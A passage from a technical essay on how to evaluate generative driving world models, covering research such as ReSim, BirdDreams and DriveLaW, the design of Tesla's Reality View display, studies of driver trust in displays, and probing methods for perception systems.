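VaViM's row shows the risk of relying on one score. Almost none of its road users vanished, but its motion score was the lowest in the table. If the car in a video hardly moves, few objects pass in front of one another, so few are likely to disappear.

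DrivingGen relies on recordings of what really happened, so it does not try different actions from the same opening. It also doesn't let a driving policy act inside the generated scenes. It therefore measures persistence and path-following but not reactions.

### Worlds in which nothing goes wrong

Real driving footage contains few crashes, so a world model trained on it may not learn to predict the results of bad driving. In *ReSim* (2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues found that models trained only on competent driving generate safe but inaccurate futures. For example, when the researchers gave Vista a path that steered off the road, the generated car did not follow it.

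To fix this, they had a car drive badly in the CARLA simulator, where crashes harm no one. In some runs a competent program drove, and in others the speed and steering were random. They added the 88,000 simulated clips to about 4 million online driving videos and 85,000 real clips with recorded paths, so simulated driving made up about 2% of the total.

The researchers then tested whether generated videos followed the path they were given, using 540 clips from a Waymo dataset that the model had not trained on. Real footage scored 0.58 on their measure of path error, which is roughly the best score a model could get. ReSim scored 0.86, and a version without the simulated clips scored 1.18. The simulated clips therefore removed about half of the avoidable error, even though the test used ordinary paths that human drivers had taken. No recordings existed for dangerous paths, so the researchers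 asked people to compare videos, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and path-following.

Another experiment tested whether generated outcomes are good enough to choose between plans. Yang and colleagues took 300 difficult scenes in which one of two planners failed and the other succeeded. The world model generated a video for each plan, and a second network, trained on crashes and other infractions in CARLA, scored each video. The car then followed the plan with the higher score.

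| How the car's path was chosen | Driving score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
| Better-looking future according to Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| Better-looking future according to ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| Better-looking future according to ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice every time | 94.2 |

Choosing with Vista's videos was worse than averaging the two plans without looking at any video. A world model that shows safe outcomes for bad plans makes those plans look as good as the alternatives. Choosing with ReSim's videos worked better but still fell 20 points short of a perfect choice.

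These results also weaken the inference that GAIA-1 had learned to generalise to unusual situations. Yang and colleagues did not test GAIA-1, but its training footage, like Vista's, came from real roads. If it generates a smooth recovery after the car swerves towards oncoming traffic, that may be because it has learned how drivers avoid collisions or only because it never learned what a collision looks like.

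Comma.ai ran into a different problem when it trained a driving policy in simulated scenes. One of the simulators that Goff and colleagues describe shifts recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. This leaves small distortions, which grow as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. The policy can learn to steer by these distortions, because they reveal how far it has strayed from the human driver's path. Real video has no such distortions, so the policy loses that cue on the road. The tight limit on comma.ai's encoder is meant to prevent the policy from learning to rely on them.

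A person watching the same video might not notice the distortions. A policy can therefore drive perfectly in a generated street for reasons that have nothing to do with the street, and this would not show in the picture or the driving score. Comma.ai's newer world model avoids shifting old footage, but it is also given real footage of the end of the drive, so an object that persists in a rollout may have come from that footage rather than from the model's memory.

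### Traffic that makes room

When a simulator replays other vehicles from a recording, they can't react, so a replayed car will drive straight into one that cuts in front of it. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model designed to predict such reactions. From a single camera image, it generates two videos together, one from the driver's viewpoint and one from overhead, with roads and vehicles as simple coloured shapes. The overhead view covers a square about 69 metres across. A vehicle that moves 10 pixels in this view has always travelled the same distance, whereas in the driver's view the distance depends on how far away the vehicle is. The networks that generate the two videos exchange information throughout.

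The overhead view also helps the model keep the car on its planned path. Before generating each new stretch of video, BirdDreams shifts and rotates its latest overhead frame to match that path, which shows how the scene would look if only the car moved. The network then adds the movement of other road users. On one set of 200 clips, the generated car was on average 3.8 metres from the planned path, compared with 5.9 metres for a similar model that generates only the driver's view.

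In selected examples, a crossing vehicle stops when the car goes ahead instead of yielding, and a following vehicle slows after the car cuts in. Seo and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of videos from BirdDreams and the driver's-view model. Both models had received the same opening frames, altered path and road layout. In 375 judgements of which video had more realistic traffic, participants preferred BirdDreams in 57%, the other model in 24%, and neither in 19%. When they preferred one video, they marked the faults in the other.

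| Fault marked, as a share of all judgements | BirdDreams | Driver's-view model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No appropriate reaction | 11% | 19% |

Reactions improved least. Participants marked a missing reaction in nearly half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost, more often than either of the other two faults. The overhead view apparently does more to stop vehicles from sliding through one another than to make them react.

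The participants were also judging realism, not accuracy. They could see that a car ought to brake, but not whether it would have braked in time. Seo and colleagues generated several futures from the same opening and action, changing only the random noise, and in some pairs one future ended in a collision and the other did not. Someone who saw only one of them could conclude that the manoeuvre was safe or that it was dangerous, depending on which one they saw. To estimate the risk, an engineer would need to know what share of rollouts end in a collision and whether that share matches real traffic, which no recording can show for a manoeuvre nobody made.

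### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can produce almost faultless output without a coherent model of what it describes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi routes in New York. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between intersections. Given a start and a destination, the transformers nearly always proposed legal turns and reached the right place.

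The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the directions implied. It contained streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. These faults mattered when a journey left the usual route. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

Checking one turn at a time could not have exposed this, because most intersections allow much the same turns. Vafa and colleagues based better tests on a simple principle. If two histories h₁ and h₂ lead to the same place, the same continuations should be possible from both:

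F(h₁) = F(h₂)

where F(h) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after history h. If the histories lead to different places, some continuation should be possible after one and not after the other, and the model should recognise the difference. The transformers often failed both tests.

An engineer could apply the same principle to a driving world model by generating two rollouts, one in which the car drives round the block clockwise and one in which it drives anticlockwise, both returning to the van. The street should be the same in both. Each frame could look convincing even if a hedge had replaced the van in one rollout.

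The taxi experiment also fits ReSim's results. Transformers trained on random walks through the city recovered a much more coherent map than those trained on efficient routes. Efficient routes use a small set of sensible roads, much as competent drivers stay in their lanes, and training only on such driving does little to make a network represent anything else.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video models more directly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They generated simple two-dimensional videos of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell, so that they knew the correct motion exactly. Diffusion models trained on these videos made almost perfect predictions for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, errors were around ten times larger, and neither bigger models nor more data of the same kind solved the problem.

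In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. When the opening frames showed a ball of medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one from training. In another, models trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the nearest training example and had not learned a general law. If driving models do the same, a child who runs into the road unusually fast could slow to an ordinary walk in the rollout, and the video would still look natural.

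More varied training helped the models handle new combinations of familiar elements. In scenes with several interacting objects, increasing the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically wrong videos from 67% to 10%. The models were small and trained only on coloured shapes, so world models trained on millions of street videos may not fail in exactly the same ways.

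*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same gap in a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. After further training to output the forces on the planets, the network produced forces that did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. An engineer who saw only the orbits would have had no reason to doubt that the network had learned the law.

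A flawed world model may still be good enough for a particular job. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing six versions of a driving policy in generated scenes and in real vehicles. The two rankings agreed for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. With only six versions, though, the usual 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The agreement also concerns which policy is better overall, and is little evidence of whether any single generated event would have happened.

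### When another network does the driving

Even a perfect test of a world model may reveal nothing about the car, because a different network often drives it, as at comma.ai and Waymo. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The driving network, called the policy, receives generated camera images and chooses a path, the simulator moves the car, and the world model generates the next images. The world model can stay frozen while engineers train the policy this way. Tesla has described a learned simulator for similar purposes.

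If a pedestrian vanishes from a rollout in such a system, the error is in the world model, and the driving model may still handle real pedestrians well. The two networks may share training footage and therefore some weaknesses, but an engineer would have to measure how much their weaknesses overlap before using one network as evidence about the other.

Engineers can at least test whether generated images affect the driving model as real ones do. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Waymo, compared the paths that an end-to-end planner chose on real videos with those it chose on generated versions of the same scenes. Similar paths suggest that the generated scenes preserve what matters to that planner. The researchers could then change one condition, such as the weather, and see from the planner's driving where it struggled.

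*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar check on recorded frames, comparing the planner's output on real and generated images. The planned position four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed 99.0% of the time. This is good evidence for scenes near the recorded path, but it doesn't cover the unfamiliar views that appear once the car leaves that path. The 1% of frames where the decisions differed could also include the ones that matter most.

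Some designs link generated futures more closely to driving. MILE can decode imagined futures from the same state its policy uses. *DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a modern video generator. Its video network has about 2 billion parameters and predicts future frames by removing noise in 30 steps. A planner with 133 million parameters takes the video network's internal features as input and produces a path for the next four seconds.

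The video network's features help the planner. On NAVSIM, a planning test based on recorded drives, DriveLaW scored 89.1 out of 100. The same kind of planner scored 86.5 with features from a vision-language model and 84.1 with features from an overhead-map network. Training the video network on more driving footage also raised the score, from 85.9 with none to 89.1 with 7.6 million clips. *World Models* (2026) calls it an open question how far photorealistic generation improves planning. DriveLaW's results suggest that learning to generate video can help, but the planner doesn't need the finished video.

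The planner works better when the picture is still mostly noise. It takes its features from the first of the 30 steps. With features from step 5, its score fell to 86.9, and with features from step 10, it fell to 23.2. Xia and colleagues suggest that later steps fill the features with visual detail that interferes with decisions. That may explain the small drop at step 5. It seems less likely to explain the much larger drop at step 10, where the score for passenger comfort went from 100 to 0, as if the planner could no longer use its input.

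The video is therefore closer to the driving than a separate simulator's would be, but it still isn't a picture of what the planner received. The later steps draw on the real past frames again and can add a pedestrian who was absent from the first-step features or remove one who was present. BirdDreams has a similar gap. Seo and colleagues added a part that predicts the car's own path, but the model makes this prediction without finishing the overhead picture. The error over three seconds was 0.295 metres, compared with 0.318 for the version without an overhead view.

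A more direct check on DriveLaW would freeze the whole system after its final training stage, which changes both the video network and the planner, and train a new decoder on the first-step features alone. If that decoder drew the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van in most samples, and the controls showed that it wasn't just filling in a likely scene, then the information was available to the planner. A separate measurement would show whether the planned path slowed down for the pedestrian.

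## Tesla's generated road view and what viewers can learn from it

Tesla's Reality View runs in customers' cars while they are on the road, unlike most of the systems described so far, which ran in simulators or on recorded drives. The first customers received it on November 21, 2026 with version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, and Tesla planned a wider release for December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. It needs Tesla's AI4 computer, also called HW4.

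Tesla's release notes, as Faisal describes them, call the display a real-time generative view from a virtual camera above the car. It shows the road, the traffic and the car's planned path. *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the virtual camera swings round to face the front of the car when it reverses, then returns to a position behind and above the car when it moves off again. Blue arrows mark the next turn, and pins mark parking spaces the car might use.

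### Older displays

钛媒体's *四大工程秘密*, the most detailed press account of the new design, explains that for Tesla's previous display, the driving computer produced a list of detected objects and lane lines, and a 3D graphics engine placed a ready-made model at each position. In 2020 the display showed coloured wireframes on a black background, with plain boxes for other cars. A separate parking display drew the outlines of nearby objects.

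Mistakes on the old display were fairly easy to interpret. If a van was missing, the detector had probably not reported it, because the graphics engine had no information about what streets usually look like and could not fill one in. But the engine could show only the kinds of object it had models for, so it would have left out a fallen branch, or drawn it as something else, even if the car was already steering round it.

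The old display also may not have shown what the car based its driving on. According to 钛媒体, Tesla gradually removed hand-designed outputs such as boxes from the path between cameras and steering, starting with version 12 of FSD. A box on the screen could then be correct without affecting how the car drove, like comma.ai's lane lines.

Many cars have a surround view, which stretches images from several cameras over a virtual bowl. 钛媒体 points out that these images warp when the viewpoint rises or turns. But everything in them comes from a camera, so a pedestrian in a surround view was really there. Reality View generates every pixel, so it can show the scene from any viewpoint, but it could also show a pedestrian who wasn't there.

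### The reported design

Outsiders know about the design mainly from posts by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and its vice-president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy. The trade press has relayed and interpreted these posts. Tesla has not disclosed the size or internal structure of the encoder.

Tesla calls that encoder the Universal Vision Encoder. It takes in video from the car's cameras and the car's own motion, and outputs a new set of features, the latent, 18 times a second. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos as well as footage from its cars, and also uses it in its taxis and humanoid robots. 钛媒体 writes that the features include depth, outlines, motion and the paths of pedestrians who are briefly hidden, but gives no supporting test results.

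The features then go to two separate networks. The policy network, with about 3 billion parameters, outputs steering, acceleration, braking and gear changes. The other network generates the pictures and has about 1 billion parameters, according to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026) and both Chinese accounts.

The generator doesn't start from pure noise each time. It takes its own previous output, adds some noise, and removes the noise again with the latest features as a guide. Each run produces eight frames at the resolution of the car's screen, and the work is spread over four encoder cycles. The timing fits exactly:

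4 cycles ÷ 18 per second = 8 frames ÷ 36 per second ≈ 222 milliseconds

So each piece of video takes as long to play as the next one takes to make.

Musk describes the generator as a conditional mean-flow model. 钛媒体 traces the method to MeanFlow, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT published in May 2025. Where comma.ai's diffusion model takes 15 short steps from noise to image, a mean-flow network learns the average direction over a whole stretch of the path. If v is the direction at one moment, and the picture has noise level τ and should reach the lower level r, the average is

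u(x_τ, r, τ) = (1 / (τ − r)) ∫ v(x_s, s) ds, with s running from r to τ

and one jump takes the picture all the way to a clean image:

x₀ = x_τ + τ u(x_τ, 0, τ)

Working out that integral for every training example would be slow. Differentiating the definition along the path avoids it, since it gives

u = v − (τ − r) du/dτ

which involves only the direction at a single moment and the rate at which the average itself changes. "Conditional" means that the network also receives other inputs, in this case the encoder's features.

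The generator takes so few steps that it fits into half of one of the computer's six neural-network accelerators. 新智元 estimates that half at 20 trillion operations a second, out of about 240 trillion for the whole computer. The release notes also state that the new view needs less computing power than the separate signals behind the old display.

### Gaussian splatting and the world simulator

Tesla had already shown two other ways to generate street scenes. At a computer-vision conference in October 2025, Elluswamy described a version of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along that line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and adds up their colours:

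C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏ (1 − αⱼ), with j running over the blobs in front of blob i

Here cᵢ is a blob's colour and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. An opaque blob in front leaves almost no weight for the ones behind it.

The usual method needs photographs from widely spaced angles and often takes tens of minutes for a single static scene. According to 钛媒体, Tesla's network produces the blobs directly from the car's cameras in about 220 milliseconds, even for scenes with moving cars and pedestrians. For a generative check, the blobs have an advantage over video because each one has a position in space. An engineer can measure how far away a reconstructed pedestrian is and compare that with a lidar reading. With a generated video, the engineer would have to estimate positions from the pixels.

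The second system is a world simulator. It takes a sequence of driving actions and generates matching video for all eight of the car's cameras. Tesla uses it to replay rare hazards from new angles and to test the driving model in accidents that would be too dangerous to stage. 钛媒体 reports that the simulator's training data comes from a fleet that records the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Musk called the simulator nearly "pixel-perfect" and described Reality View's generator as a condensed version of it.

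Condensing, or distilling, a network normally means training a small network to reproduce a large one's output. The small generator has therefore probably learned much of what the simulator learned about how streets usually look. This makes its pictures convincing, including the parts it fills in.

### What the design lets a viewer infer

In simplified form, with Z for the features, G for the picture, ε for the noise and a for the car's action, the reported design is

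Gₙ = g(Zₙ, Gₙ₋₁, ε)

aₙ = π(Zₙ)

The features appear in both lines, so the picture can be evidence about the encoder. If a pedestrian is in plain view of the cameras but never appears on the screen, the encoder may have missed them. The policy π doesn't use the picture or help produce it, so a fault inside the policy would leave the picture unchanged.

The previous picture, Gₙ₋₁, is a complication. If Tesla mixes in noise in the usual way, the generator starts from

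x_τ = τε + (1 − τ)Gₙ₋₁

so at τ = 0.5 the old picture and the noise have equal weight. Tesla has not published the value it uses. The more of the old picture survives, the longer a pedestrian can stay on the screen after the encoder has lost them. Suppose the generator keeps an unsupported pedestrian in 80% of runs (an invented figure). After five runs, or 1.1 seconds, the chance that the pedestrian is still there is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and at 30 km/h the car has driven 9 metres.

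Tesla's engineers could test for this by restarting the generator from pure noise with the same features. If the pedestrian disappears, it was carried over from the earlier picture. The generator can presumably start this way already, because there is no previous picture when the driver switches the car on.

A child who has just run into the road could also be missing from the screen because the picture is old. If a run begins when the newest features arrive and takes 222 milliseconds, those features are 222 milliseconds old when the first frame appears and about 440 milliseconds old when the last one leaves the screen. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 1.9 metres in the shorter time and 3.7 metres in the longer. The generator might compensate by drawing the scene slightly ahead, but nobody outside Tesla knows whether it does.

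Early testers noticed a slight lag. Musk plans to feed the newest features into successive layers of the generator while it is still working, which he expects to cut the delay by about 35%. That would make the display better for drivers but a little worse as a check, because one picture would contain features from several moments and an engineer could no longer match it to a single latent.

The virtual camera's position may be the least obvious problem, because the car has no real camera there. Suppose the virtual camera is 6 metres up and 20 metres from the far side of a van 2.2 metres tall. From there, a viewer would see the head and shoulders of an adult standing 5 metres behind the van. The car's windscreen camera is lower than the van's roof and can't see that person. The generator has to fill in the area behind the van using only what the cameras saw earlier or what streets usually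 look like. An empty pavement there is therefore weak evidence that nobody is behind the van, even though it will look just as solid as the parts of the street that the cameras can see.

The policy may also use older information than the generator does. In a talk in June 2026, Elluswamy described a driving model that takes in 30 seconds of history, according to 天天值得买's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026). Musk's account of the generator mentions only recent features. If version 15's policy also takes in 30 seconds of history, it could still be accounting for a cyclist who passed behind a lorry ten seconds ago and no longer appears on the screen.

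### Wobbling kerbs and drifting letters

Viewers can already see some errors on the screen. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, notes that kerbs and lane markings sometimes morph and shift. 钛媒体 reports that the lettering on road signs drifts and warps as the car approaches, and takes this as proof that a network generates every frame.

The lettering on a generated sign is weak evidence of whether the car can read the real one. Letters cover a tiny part of the picture, and a small generator working in very few steps could easily garble them even if the features contained the full text. Watching how the car drives would be more informative. If it slows for a temporary speed limit that is illegible on the screen and absent from its map, the number must have got through the encoder.

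Clear lettering can lead viewers to overestimate what the model has learned. A red octagon nearly always has "STOP" on it, so the generator could add the word from the shape alone. A legible street name on a temporary diversion sign would be much better evidence, because the generator would be unlikely to guess it.

The moving lane markings suggest a fault in the generator if the car still drives straight. They look more serious because the car has to stay between them, but if the encoder's own estimate of the lane wobbled as much as the picture does, the car would probably weave. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a policy with memory could average out an unsteady estimate.

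### Are the hazards on the screen the ones the car recognises?

钛媒体 concludes from the shared encoder that any standing water, potholes and obstacles on the screen are the ones the driving model recognises at that moment. deCourville (2026) makes a milder claim in *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* that the view can help owners understand how the car perceives its surroundings.

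Elluswamy seems to support them. He wrote that the same end-to-end model that drives the car also draws the scene. His statement fits Musk's description if "model" includes the encoder and both networks that follow it, but it doesn't imply that the picture passes through the 3 billion parameters that determine the steering.

The claim by 钛媒体 holds only if a hazard on the screen comes from the current features and the policy registers it there. The first condition can fail because the generator fills in missing detail or carries over parts of the previous picture. The second can fail even when the picture is perfect, since the policy uses the features separately. The policy may also respond to a hazard that the screen doesn't show. For example, it could brake for a faint sign of a pedestrian that the generator smooths away.

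Tesla also hasn't said whether it trained the encoder and the generator together. If it did, the features may include details used only to generate the picture, as with MILE's maps.

The best evidence for the claim is an early user's clip, which 新智元 describes. At night, a large broken branch lay across the lane. Reality View drew the branch, and the car reversed a little to make room, then drove round it over the grass on the left. Fallen branches are so rare that a generator would hardly ever add one by default, so the information almost certainly came through the encoder. The manoeuvre is separate evidence that the policy responded to something in the lane, though it may have registered only an obstacle rather than a branch.

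Another owner was amazed that FSD could "recognise" ocean waves. This is much weaker evidence, because any network that has learned from enough video will put waves on a stretch of sea, and the policy has no reason to take account of them.

Press accounts describe a few other incidents in which readers can at least partly compare the screen, the road and the driving. Reed (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out V15 Reality View for Full Self-Driving*, repeats one from Tesla's forum on Reddit, which is weak evidence. Nedelea describes two more from a 25-minute drive by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt.

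| Incident | On the screen | What the car did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch across the lane at night | Branch drawn | Drove round it | 新智元 |
| Repaired patch of road | Not reported | Reacted as if to a pothole | Reed |
| Person running across a car park | Not reported | Braked before Merritt noticed the person | Nedelea |
| Driver taps a different parking space | Car's chosen space marked | Ignored the tap | Nedelea |
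| Kerbs and lane markings | Morph and shift | No effect reported | Anderson |

The repaired patch would have been the most useful case if somebody had recorded the screen. Nobody did, so the report shows only that the car made a mistake. A pothole in the picture would have suggested that the error came from the encoder, which may represent a dark patch and a hole in much the same way. Smooth tarmac would have made the policy the more likely source.

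The parking incident is a different kind of mismatch, because the fault was in the link between the screen and the driving. The picture of the car park may have been accurate. 新智元 writes that tapping another pin makes the car change its destination at once, but when Merritt tried it, nothing happened. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD back on.

By early December 2026, two weeks after the release, no systematic study had compared Reality View with the road or with the car's behaviour. Owners' clips are no substitute for one, partly because people choose the impressive and absurd ones to share, and partly because serious errors should be rare. Tesla claims that the new encoder makes critical interventions 25 times less frequent. It has published no baseline, but Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that this would mean about one critical intervention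 per 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would then have one every four years, and would have to be looking at the screen at the time to see what Reality View showed.

Tesla could do such a study itself. In his June talk, Elluswamy listed readable outputs that Tesla's driving model can produce alongside its actions, including objects, occupied space and 3D Gaussians. Engineers could search recorded drives for moments when these outputs don't match the generated picture, then check both against the camera footage.

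### Whether people notice the errors

Until then, drivers are best placed to catch a mismatch. Nobody has tested how well they do this with Reality View, but researchers have studied simpler displays.

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured in the objects that an automated car had recognised, as if on an augmented-reality windscreen. They ran two online studies, one with 32 people watching a simulation and one with 41 people watching real footage labelled by a vision network. The overlay improved people's awareness of the situation and required little mental effort.

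This is encouraging for displays of perception in general. But the colours lay directly on top of the real objects, so an uncoloured pedestrian would be easy to notice. With Reality View, the driver has to look from the road to a central screen, find the same place from a different viewpoint, and remember what was there. Drivers who are more aware of a scene may also still miss the car's errors in it.

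A larger online study of 216 people by Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) compared displays of what a car detects, predicts and plans. People rated the prediction displays worst. Those who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities, but the overall results suggested that people trusted automated cars too much.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) found a similar spillover in *What Did My Car Say?*, a simulated-driving study with 232 people. Participants who received wrong explanations of what the car was doing rated its driving ability lower, although it drove in exactly the same way. The explanations were verbal, so the result may not carry over fully to pictures. If it does, owners who see lane markings wobble on the screen will trust the driving less, even if only the generator is at fault. Beautiful pictures could just as easily lead owners to trust the driving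 too much.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested this second danger with image classifiers in *HIVE*, a set of experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants saw explanations of the classifiers' answers, including heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph behind an answer. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they had to choose the correct answer from four, with an explanation for each, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

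Drivers have an advantage over those participants. Many of the participants' photographs showed bird species that most people can't tell apart, but anyone can see whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. However, the driver has to look at the right moment. Suppose a driver looks at the screen for one second in every 20, and a pedestrian is missing from the picture for two seconds. The chance that the driver is looking during any part of those two seconds is (1 + 2)/20, or 15%. Looking twice as often would double that chance, but also double the time spent not watching the road.

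A display of the car's uncertainty may be more useful than a lifelike street. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested such a display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could handle the conditions, and the other did not. The group with the indicator trusted the car less and took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. Reality View's sharp pictures give no comparable warning when the encoder's estimate of a half-hidden pedestrian is uncertain.

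### Distraction, and the case for the arrows

The obvious objection to Reality View is that it may distract drivers from the road. DaSilva (2026) raises it in the headline *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*. FSD still depends on the driver's attention, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page states that the features require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous.

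Version 15 has stronger driver monitoring, which Anderson reports works with hats and sunglasses, and FSD is supposed to switch off if the driver stares at the screen. But a system that reacts to long stares may allow many short glances. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied such glances in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, using 290 occasions on which motorway drivers switched off Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system. With the system on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than when they drove themselves. Most often they looked down or towards the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving. Of these glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel 61 metres.

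That was before the central screen showed a live video of the street, and no published measurements show whether Reality View has made the glances longer. Concern about realistic displays is older than systems like FSD. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on driver distraction advise against photorealistic images in navigation displays when the detail isn't needed to find the way, although a driver supervising FSD does have some reason to look at a picture of the traffic.

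The display is useful mostly because it shows what the car is about to do. Nedelea mentions a floating arrow that shows which roundabout exit the car will take, and thinks the graphics also proved useful during parking, because the driver could see both the surroundings and the space the car had picked. A driver who sees the arrow pointing to the wrong exit can intervene before the car turns, whereas without the arrow the first sign would be the steering wheel moving.

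The arrows and pins show the car's plan, which the street behind them does not, so they are the part of the screen most closely tied to the policy. If an arrow points straight through a visible puddle, the driver learns that the car plans to drive through it, which the puddle alone could not show. But Tesla could have drawn the arrows over the old grey models, which would give the driver less to look at. The realistic view is easier to justify in a car park, where the car is moving slowly and the driver needs to recognise a particular space.

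On the open road, a driver can safely use the picture only as a reason for more caution. If someone visible through the windscreen is missing from the screen, the driver has good reason to cover the brake, whichever network caused the omission. If the person does appear, the driver should still watch them just as carefully, because the car may not slow down.

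## Comparison with labelled outputs, probes, attention maps and verbal explanations

Engineers can also examine a perception system without generating pictures. They can score its labelled outputs against the correct answers, train a small classifier to find one fact in its latent, map the parts of the camera image that affect its output, or have it explain its driving in words. On the street with the parked van, each method would give a different kind of evidence about the half-hidden pedestrian.

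### Labelled outputs

An output is labelled if somebody has recorded the correct answer, which engineers can check it against. An object detector outputs a box and a category for each object. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel, and an occupancy network estimates whether each small cell of space contains something.

To score a detector, engineers first have people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images. A program then pairs the detector's boxes with the people's boxes of the same category and accepts a pair if the boxes' overlap, the shared area divided by the total area, reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. If H is the number of accepted pairs, M the number of labelled objects without a partner, and F the number of the detector's boxes without one, then

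recall = H / (H + M) and precision = H / (H + F)

A detector that finds 950 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians and reports 50 who aren't there has 95% recall and 95% precision. Segmentation and occupancy scores usually measure how much the predicted and labelled pixels or cells overlap, one category at a time.

These error rates depend partly on the labellers' conventions. Suppose a labeller draws a box around the whole pedestrian behind the van, guessing where the hidden parts are, and the detector's box covers only the visible 40% of that area. The overlap is 0.4, so the program records both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found the pedestrian.

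The simplest labelled output is a one-word answer. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) asked six small vision-language models, one of them tuned for driving scenes, short questions about simulated street images. The images were identical except for one detail, so the correct answers were certain. The models were right 87% to 100% of the time when asked whether there was a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, but did no better than guessing, at 45% to 53%, when asked which way the pedestrian was walking.

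An engineer can see from this what kind of fact the models get wrong, and how often. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 87% is about 79% to 92%.

The main weakness of labelled outputs is that they can't expose errors about anything nobody thought to label. Theodoridis and colleagues asked about pedestrians, traffic barrels, bicycles and a truck's indicator lights, but a perfect score on all of these wouldn't show whether a model registers a fallen branch. Occupancy is better here because a branch fills cells even without a category, but a filled cell doesn't show what is in it.

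Driving from a short list of labelled facts can also make a car drive worse. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) reports that steering from hand-chosen measurements, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, made an earlier system's control at least 40% less accurate. It also calls such measurements a limited vocabulary for explaining what a car does. Labelled outputs that are only for display, like comma.ai's lane lines, avoid this problem, but the car doesn't drive by them.

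### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to read one chosen fact from a latent. To test for pedestrians at the kerb, they would run thousands of street scenes through the frozen driving model, save the latents, and label each one according to whether somebody was standing there. A linear probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where z is the latent, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for scenes with a pedestrian and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on streets it has never trained on, the latent contains information about pedestrians at the kerb in a form that is easy to extract.

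A larger probe can succeed for a worse reason. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the features of a language network. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

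selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its part-of-speech score was slightly higher, but is much weaker evidence about the features because the probe was so good at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

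A decoder such as MILE's is much larger than any of these probes and could memorise a lot about particular streets. Engineers could adapt the control task by giving every street in the training footage a random symbol and training the decoder to draw that symbol in a corner of the picture. If the decoder draws the right symbols on later drives down the same streets, it can recognise streets from the latent, and the kerbs and parked vans in its pictures may come from memory.

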